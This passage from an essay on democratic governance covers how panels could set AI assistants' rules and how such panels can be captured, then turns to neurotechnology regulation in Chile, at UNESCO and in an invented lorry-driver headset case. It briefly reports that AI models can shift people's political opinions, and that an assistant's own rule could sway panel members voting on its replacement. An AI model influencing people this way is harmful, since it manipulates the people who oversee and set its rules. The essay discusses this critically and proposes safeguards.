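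The remaining approach does not require a new institution. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, much as a human employee should refuse to commit a crime for an employer. In a democracy, the law already comes from a procedure in which every citizen has a vote. The woman who would not defer to 100 strangers has less reason to complain about an assistant that refuses to break a law passed by her elected representatives, even if she voted against those representatives.

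Existing law doesn't settle most of what the assistant should say to the son. It may forbid the assistant to arrange the journey, but it's unlikely to determine whether the assistant should mention palliative care first, or how to answer if he begins to doubt his mother's reasons. The law also differs between his country and the clinic's, so somebody has to choose which country's law applies when booking an appointment is legal in one and helping is a crime in the other. Some laws also come from unelected governments. An authoritarian state could order every assistant to report critics of the government, and an assistant aligned with existing law would need a reason beyond that law to refuse.

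These approaches can support each other. A developer could start from the law, let a panel decide what the law leaves open, and accept a contract or statute that requires it to publish its reasons for any departure from the panel's text. This may be enough for an assistant that people can easily replace. If people cannot avoid the assistant, or if it acts for a government, a legislature should at least have authorised the panel.

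### Who counts, what they value and how votes are combined

Giving the result authority makes *capture* more attractive. Whoever controls a panel at L3 controls the rule, whereas a lobbyist has little reason to influence a panel at L1 when they can approach the company directly. A convener should therefore expect capture attempts that it would not have seen in an advisory pilot.

Seth Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values to suit the person who takes it. He sorts manipulations by his three design choices: standing, measurement and aggregation. Someone can interfere while designing the system, for instance by giving standing only to allies or by asking loaded questions, or can change the society that the system measures.

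Baum's most extreme example is an actor who kills everyone with rival values. An AI system designed to follow the values of everyone now alive would then treat the killer's values as society's, and this design might give people a reason to kill. Baum adds that genocide has already left the values of Indigenous peoples underrepresented in any count of living people's values.

Less violent versions of this can happen without bad intent. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, and 500 of them support its new rule. Of the 500 opponents, 200 cancel their subscriptions in protest. If the next panel's lottery draws only on current users, its pool is 800 people, of whom 500, or 62.5%, support the rule. Nobody has changed their mind, but the company can truthfully report that support among users has grown. Drawing members from the general population avoids this and also gives the mother a chance of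 being selected.

People's values can also change because someone sets out to change them. Experiments have shown that conversations with AI models can shift people's political opinions, so a company or government may be able to influence a vote without many skilled campaigners. Hearing both sides for several days may protect panel members, but a member who talks to an AI assistant every evening may come to trust it more than the witnesses.

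A panel is also easier to sway than an electorate because it has fewer members. If a referendum with ten million voters is heading for 52% to 48%, a campaigner has to change at least 200,000 votes to stop it. On a panel split 52 to 48, changing three votes is enough. The developer's own product might also influence members. Those who want to understand assisted dying are likely to ask an AI assistant, possibly the one whose rule they are writing. If its current rule makes it stress palliative care and give little information about foreign clinics, that rule will influence how they vote on its replacement.

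Not every such influence is bad. Baum's definition is broad enough to include teaching ethics, which he thinks is very arguably a good thing, and it would also cover a convener's briefing. His definition usefully avoids disputes about where persuasion ends and deception begins, but a convener who wants to stop abuse can't avoid them. One workable test is whether the other members know about an attempt at influence and have time to answer it.

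The way votes are combined can also let a minority capture the result. Suppose a global company divides its 100 members into five regional groups of 20 and adopts a rule if majorities in three groups approve it. If 40 members support the rule and are spread evenly, with eight in each group, it loses in every group. If the groups instead contain 11, 11, 11, 4 and 3 supporters, it passes. Drawing boundaries so that a minority wins is called *gerrymandering*, and whoever decides which countries form a region can use opinion polls to do it.

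AI systems that summarise public comments can bias the overall result, with nothing to limit how far. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. The models also tended to underrepresent the world's moral diversity. If such models drafted a constitution from hundreds of millions of answers, it might have the same bias. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to leave a record of the positions they abandoned. She accepts that a few companies would still control all of them.

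### Agendas, standards and publicity

The easiest way for a developer to capture the process may be to choose the question rather than interfere with the vote. It can ask 100 people how gently its assistant should talk about death without ever asking whether it may keep the recordings. If the developer also pays for the exercise, the firm that supplies the facilitators knows that the developer will decide on next year's contract, and may soften a critical briefing without being told to. When a convener lets the developer both choose the topic and fund the process, the developer keeps much of the authority that L3 was supposed to transfer.

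The panel can also lose control of the result after the vote. Suppose it decides that an assistant may help with the journey only if the sick person has agreed to it. A technical committee then has to define agreement, and it might require a conversation with the mother or merely a box ticked by her son. In the European Union, high-risk systems that follow certain official technical standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, so a standard can settle in practice what a law left vague. Large companies can pay engineers to attend years of drafting meetings, which a patients' association usually can't afford. Baum also warns of the social engineering of designers, in which an outsider tricks or pressures the people who build the system.

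Finally, a company may consult a panel only so that it can say it did. It has no need to manipulate the process, because it never meant to follow the result. This wastes the participants' time. Critics who demand a say will also be told that the public has already had one, and the next convener will find it harder to recruit.

| Route | Warning sign | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The convener changes the eligibility rules shortly before a contested vote | Fix the eligible population early and let excluded people appeal to an outside body | Recruitment takes longer, and some appeals will be frivolous |
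| What people value | Several members repeat the same claim, which no witness made | Disclose all contacts with members and give opponents time to reply | Members lose some privacy, and sessions run longer |
| How votes are combined | The convener picks the groups or the voting rule after seeing an opinion poll | Publish the rule first, then release anonymous ballots for others to recount | A bad rule is harder to fix, and small groups may be identifiable |
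| Agenda, funding and briefing | The sponsor could live with every option on the ballot | Pay through an independent fund and let members add questions | The fund needs contributors, and the agenda may lose focus |
| Technical standards | Most of the drafters work for companies that the standard will bind | Pay independent engineers and affected groups to attend, and let panel members test the draft on real cases | Standards take longer and need public money |
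| Consultation as publicity | The company announces a panel without saying what it will do with the result | Promise a published answer to every recommendation by a fixed date | The company may ask only questions whose answers it already likes |

The safeguards can work against each other. Keeping the members' names secret until they have voted protects them from lobbyists, but it also prevents journalists from checking whether any of them work for the developer. An auditor could see the list and report only conflicts of interest, but whoever appoints the auditor could then influence what gets reported.

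The convener can't leave that choice, or the rest of the table, to the public's combined values. Baum points out that a standard for telling good manipulation from bad affects those values, so it has to come from somewhere else. A convener could treat the standard as one of the limits that protect the procedure, write it down before the first lottery, and give an outside body the power to annul a vote that breaks it.

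## The steps applied to neurotechnology

A legislature regulating brain-recording headsets can choose between fixed rules and a procedure, just as the developer of an AI assistant can. Campaigners have mostly asked for fixed rules called *neurorights*, proposed human rights that would protect people's brains and minds from misuse of neurotechnology.

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, of Columbia University, has campaigned for five of them, which Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, list as follows:

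1. Mental privacy
2. Personal identity and autonomy
3. Free will and self-determination
4. Equitable access to cognitive enhancement
5. Protection from biased algorithms and automated decisions

The right to mental privacy gives fairly clear guidance, since a company that sells a customer's brain recordings without asking her breaches it. A right to free will gives much less. If an implant lifts a patient's depression and she then decides to leave her husband, her lawyer could argue the right protects her decision, while her husband's lawyer could argue the implant has already violated it. The right to enhancement assumes that improving healthy people's minds is a benefit everyone should be able to get, but some people think nobody should do it.

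Belisario and colleagues think the whole list is unnecessary. They argue that a machine that could read thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy, just as a new weapon threatens the right to life without changing what that right contains. They also object to singling out the brain for protection, because rights belong to whole persons. They quote the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who warns against mistaking expertise in neuroscience for expertise in regulation.

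Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, defend neurorights by pointing to gaps in data-protection law, which covers data that can identify a person. Hospitals once stored tissue samples that nobody could trace without a name on the label, until genetic testing made it possible. Brain recordings that look anonymous today could also become traceable. A company may also learn things from an old recording that nobody could have extracted when the customer agreed to it. This is a good reason to change data-protection law, but a weaker reason to change a constitution unless the legislature is likely to leave the gap open.

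### Chile's amendment

Chile changed its constitution. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste founded, says its part in the reform began in October 2020, when Senator Guido Girardi and four colleagues proposed an amendment. According to Belisario and colleagues, legislators found words such as "mind" and "thoughts" too hard to define, and the final text included none of the five rights.

The clause they adopted in 2021 requires science and technology to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. It leaves the conditions for using technology on people to a later law, which must especially protect "brain activity and the information derived from it", in Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues' translation.

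The Senate approved the detailed text by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the general proposal by 143 to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues find this worrying because they see little sign of a real debate. The wording may also explain the votes, since hardly anyone opposes protecting brain activity and legislators did not have to decide what protecting it would forbid. Chile's amendment therefore had the authority of an elected legislature, but it left the difficult questions for others to decide.

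### The Emotiv ruling

Judges were the first to face those questions. Emotiv, a San Francisco company, sells a headband called Insight, whose sensors detect the brain's electrical activity. Girardi, by then a former senator, bought one online and received it in March 2022. According to the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), he accepted the company's terms twice, once to open a cloud account and once to link the headband to it. His free licence did not let him export his own recordings, and he learned that Emotiv had stored them all in its cloud.

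Girardi sued, relying partly on a provision he had proposed himself, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported. He invoked the constitutional guarantees of physical and mental integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property. He said the stored recordings exposed him to hacking, surveillance and the risk of being identified from his brain data. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for research after a user closed an account. He wanted the company to delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling Insight in Chile until it had done so.

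Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented, could have withdrawn his consent at any time, and was complaining about hypothetical risks. It also argued that its research data were fully anonymous, and that Chilean law therefore treated them as statistics outside the data-protection rules. The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's claim. According to the legal scholar Bravo (2024), the court agreed with Emotiv that the risks were hypothetical and held Girardi's consent against him.

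On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It relied on a law about scientific research on human beings, which requires that a person agree to the research itself and know its purpose. The court held that a customer who accepts a company's terms in order to use a gadget has not given that consent, and that making the data anonymous later does not replace it. It found that Emotiv had violated two of the four guarantees, integrity and privacy, by selling the headband without all the relevant authorisations and before the health authority had evaluated it.

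The order was narrower than Girardi's request. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings, and it ordered the health and customs authorities to assess the headband and make sure that its sale and data handling complied with the law. It did not order a new privacy policy or suspend sales.

Belisario and colleagues argue that the court could have ordered the deletion under ordinary data-protection law, which already lets people have their data erased. They also object that the court never decided whether brain activity counts as personal data. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* replies that the amendment gives information derived from brain activity a constitutional status that ordinary data law does not. Both points can be true, since the amendment may have made little difference to this case and still matter a great deal in a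 future one.

Bravo's criticism is about who should decide. The health ministry and the public health institute had both told the appeals court that Insight needed no authorisation for sale. It needed only a customs certificate for import, which it lacked. In his view, the Supreme Court treated Insight as a research device, when regulators had treated it much like a smartwatch, without explaining what the regulators had got wrong. He thinks the court should have identified their mistake, annulled their decision and told them to decide again.

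The court wanted an authority to examine products like Insight before anyone sold them, and it sent the matter back to the health institute. But in 2024 the institute concluded that Insight is not a medical device, because Emotiv does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and that it therefore falls outside the institute's ordinary powers.

Stanford Law School points out another gap. Insight's software can turn brain signals into outputs such as stress scores, but neither the amendment nor the ruling makes clear who supervises a score once it has been calculated, or what a user can do if it is wrong. A bill meant to settle such details was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Belisario and colleagues report that, according to critics, the bill would forbid brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent, including people who have no other way to communicate. The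 critics also say its prior-consent requirement could delay emergency treatment after a stroke.

Judges were better placed than a citizens' panel to help Girardi himself, because they heard both sides, gave reasons and could make a company delete his data. They were less well placed to decide how a whole country should regulate headsets, yet the amendment left much of that decision to five judges.

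### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, combined several procedures to produce its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. An international expert group wrote the draft. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany chaired the group, and the draft drew on more than 8,000 contributions from civil society, companies, academics and governments, according to InfoMediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. In May 2025, governments met for a week to revise the draft and agreed on it unanimously, according to The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025). Member states adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand in November, and it took effect on the 12th of that month, according to Smedley (2025).

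UNESCO's framework on neurotechnology ethics has no legal force of its own. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* describes it as a set of provisions that states, research organisations and companies should consider. A worker whose employer ignores it cannot sue under it unless her country has turned it into law, though she can still cite it in an argument.

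Nobody chose the contributors by lot, so the number of contributions is little evidence of what the public thinks. The contributors informed a text that experts drafted and governments approved, so the public had at most an advisory role on the Democracy Levels scale. The governments' role is also valuable, because a rule that 194 states negotiated word by word is unlikely to reflect only one country's morality. The drawback is that a government can accept broad wording and later choose to do little about it.

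A 2026 brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions summarises the Recommendation, which covers brain recordings as well as eye movements, heart rate and other data from which someone could infer a mental state. This broader scope closes part of the gap that Chile left open. Under the Recommendation, schools should not use neurotechnology to boost the performance of healthy children, and states should prevent its use for social control, such as pressing people to conform politically.

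Its provisions on work prescribe a procedure as well as a right. Each worker must actively opt in and may opt out at any time. Employers must also consult workers and their collective bodies beforehand and decide jointly with them whether to use the technology. A government that followed these provisions would be applying a fixed standard, but the people who wear the headsets would have a part in the decision at each workplace.

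### Experts, citizens and governments

Other bodies have divided the work differently. *Soft Constitutions* (Frahm, 2022) compares how three large programmes produced *soft law*, norms that guide conduct without binding anyone. In the American BRAIN Initiative, neuroethics specialists settled most questions about values. The European Union's Human Brain Project tried to consult citizens directly. At the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, member states looked for common principles that would also help create a global market.

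A lorry driver's opinion of headsets could reach the American programme through an ethicist who had studied drivers, the European programme through a consultation if someone invited the driver, and the OECD through the driver's government. Frahm, who took part in the OECD's project, argues that such arrangements matter even when the resulting norms are voluntary, because they establish who may speak for the public. They can do this without anyone openly choosing between experts and citizens.

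The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, commissioned a public dialogue for *iHuman*, its 2019 report on devices that connect to the brain and nervous system. Participants strongly supported devices that give patients back something they have lost through injury or illness, but were less enthusiastic about improving healthy people's memory or concentration. These findings are useful to a government deciding which research to fund, but they do not help much with a headset that detects drowsiness, because it neither restores an ability nor improves one.

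The Institute of Neuroethics and the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, held two workshops in Brussels in February and May 2024. In *Towards Inclusive EU Governance of Neurotechnologies*, Salles, Rommelfanger and colleagues drew on the workshops to recommend rules that anticipate new uses, clearer definitions, and broad participation by patients and the general public. They report that scholars are concerned the public has been largely absent from debates about neurotechnology.

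The listed participants were researchers, policymakers, funders, developers and members of international organisations. They are well placed to notice that a headset sold for relaxation could become a tool for monitoring staff. But their agreement that the public should take part doesn't show what the public would say. Finding that out still requires a dialogue with people who have no professional interest in the subject, and questions about specific uses instead of neurotechnology in general.

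### Deliberating about a device that changes judgement

Some neurotechnology can change how people feel and think, including what they think of the device. Suppose 100 drivers try a headband that stimulates the brain to keep them calm. Beforehand, 35 would accept such headbands at work, and after a month, 70 would. They may have learned that the headband is comfortable and harmless, or the calm it produces may have made them less likely to object.

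A convener could ask the drivers again after a week without it. If support falls back to 35, the calming effect probably explains the change. If it stays at 70, experience is the likelier explanation, though the calming effect could also have persisted. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues cite warnings that people who stimulate their own brains at home may cause longer-lasting changes than they expect. Even a clear result would not settle which vote to count, because the calm drivers may have lost either a needless fear or a justified suspicion.

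This difficulty suggests an argument that even a pure proceduralist could accept for *mental integrity*, a person's freedom from interference with her mind. A vote has authority, or counts as evidence, only if the voters' judgements are their own. Someone who could alter those judgements without the voters' consent would control the result. So the convener has to protect mental integrity before anyone votes, and no vote may remove the protection, for the same reason that no vote may permit threats against members.

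The argument clearly supports rules against secretly stimulating a panel member's brain or requiring her to wear a stimulating device to take part. It also supports barring sponsors from recording members' brain activity to learn which witnesses persuade them and then adjusting the next briefing to match. These rules have to apply outside the meeting room too, because people form most of their opinions at home and at work. For example, a driver who believes her employer can see her reactions may stop reading union leaflets during her breaks.

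The procedure needs members to control changes to their own brains and to have been able to refuse them, but it cannot require unaltered brains. A member with Parkinson's disease may need her implant to sit through a hearing, and excluding people with implants would remove some of those who know most about them. Antidepressants, coffee and a bad night's sleep also affect judgement. These conditions give a convener little reason to stop a healthy adult from buying a calming headband or to forbid a company to sell sleep data with the user's specific consent, and they do not support a right to enhancement.

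Basing the right to mental integrity on fair deliberation also protects too few people. A care home that stimulated the brain of a man with advanced dementia to keep him quiet would wrong him, but it would not distort any democratic procedure, because he doesn't vote or sit on panels. The obvious reason it would wrong him is that the care home has no right to alter his mind for its own convenience, and that reason applies equally to people who vote. A full right to mental integrity therefore needs its own moral defence. Fair deliberation requires part of that right, which is why a majority should not be able to vote that part away.

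Even that part leaves many practical questions open. A headset that checks only whether a driver is falling asleep does not change her opinions or reveal her politics, so a proceduralist can't reject it just by appealing to the conditions of a fair vote.

### A constructed example: headsets for lorry drivers

Suppose a parliament has to decide whether haulage firms may require their drivers to wear an attention-monitoring headset. This example and all its figures are invented.

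Parliament fixes three limits before it convenes a panel. No employer may stimulate a driver's brain without her free consent, use the recordings to learn anything except whether she is alert while driving, or apply a rule that treats drivers unequally because of their race or a disability. Parliament then must decide whether to make voluntary use a fourth limit. If it adopts UNESCO's standard as a fixed right, employers may not require headsets, leaving the panel nothing to decide on the main question.

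The standard protects the driver, but a cyclist beside the lorry has not agreed to share the road with someone who is falling asleep. Chile's clause would not settle the conflict, because the driver could cite her mental integrity and the cyclist his physical integrity. Parliament therefore makes voluntary use the default, which the panel can change only if most of its drivers and most of its other members agree.

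**Participants.** Parliament draws 60 members from the general population and 40 from the register of lorry drivers. If lorry drivers are 1% of adults, a simple lottery for all 100 seats would have a 37% chance of selecting none. The drivers include some who have worn a headset at work and some who have refused one. Haulage firms can give evidence but have no seats. Nobody wears a headset during the sessions, and employers never learn how their drivers voted.

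**Expert input.** Engineers estimate that drivers are drowsy in 1% of driving hours. The headset sounds an alarm in 90% of those hours, and also in 5% of the hours when the driver is fully awake. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{drowsy} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

In 10,000 hours of driving, the headset would catch 90 of the 100 drowsy hours and raise a false alarm in 495 hours when the driver was alert. The panel decides whether that many false alarms is acceptable. Its decision may depend on how the alarms are used, since a beep in the cab is only a nuisance but an entry in a personnel file could get a driver fired.

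The engineers also have to report which drivers get the false alarms. Salles and colleagues note that electroencephalography, the recording method such headsets use, is still poorly adapted to people of African descent. If the false-alarm rate is 10% for some drivers and 5% for others, a firm that disciplines drivers after a certain number of alarms may breach the limit on unequal treatment. A driver on the panel also asks whether shorter shifts would prevent more accidents than headsets, and the experts have to answer because members can add questions.

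**Aggregation.** Members vote on three proposals and may accept as many as they like.

| Proposal | Public members who accept it (of 60) | Drivers who accept it (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers may offer a headset, and drivers may refuse it | 39 | 34 | 73 |
| Employers may require a headset that warns only the driver and stores nothing | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Employers may require a headset and see the data | 21 | 2 | 23 |

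If parliament had asked only whether employers may require the headset that stores nothing, the panel would have said yes by 59 to 41. With all three proposals on the ballot, the voluntary headset has the most support, but it could still lose a direct contest with the requirement. If every member accepts at least one of the two, then 32 members accept both. The requirement would win by 51 to 49 if 24 of those 32 preferred it.

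Among the drivers, however, 26 of 40 accept only the voluntary headset, so the requirement fails under the rule parliament announced. It would also have failed if parliament had asked for a two-thirds majority of the whole panel. The drivers' veto is easy to defend while the benefit to other people is uncertain, but it would be much harder to defend if good evidence showed that compulsory headsets would save many cyclists' lives.

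The veto protects the drivers only because parliament made voluntary use the default. Without that default, firms could use employment contracts to require headsets until both groups agreed on a rule.

**Authority.** The panel cannot make law, so parliament promises to vote on the panel's recommendation within six months and to publish reasons for any change. The statute gives the labour inspectorate power over headsets whether or not they count as medical devices, which avoids the gap that appeared in Chile. It also defines refusal, because otherwise a firm could give its best routes to drivers who wear the headset and still call wearing it voluntary.

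The panel therefore decides some example cases. A firm may not make night work conditional on wearing the headset, and it may not pay a bonus for wearing one, because a driver who is behind with her rent could hardly refuse the bonus. The panel also follows UNESCO's provision on joint decisions and requires a firm to get the agreement of its drivers' representatives before it offers headsets.

After two years, a new panel will review the rule using accident records that the first panel did not have. It will need to interpret them carefully, because drivers who volunteer for a headset may already be more cautious than those who refuse. Firms could introduce the headsets at different times, in an order drawn by lot, so that the new panel can compare whole firms rather than volunteers with everyone else.
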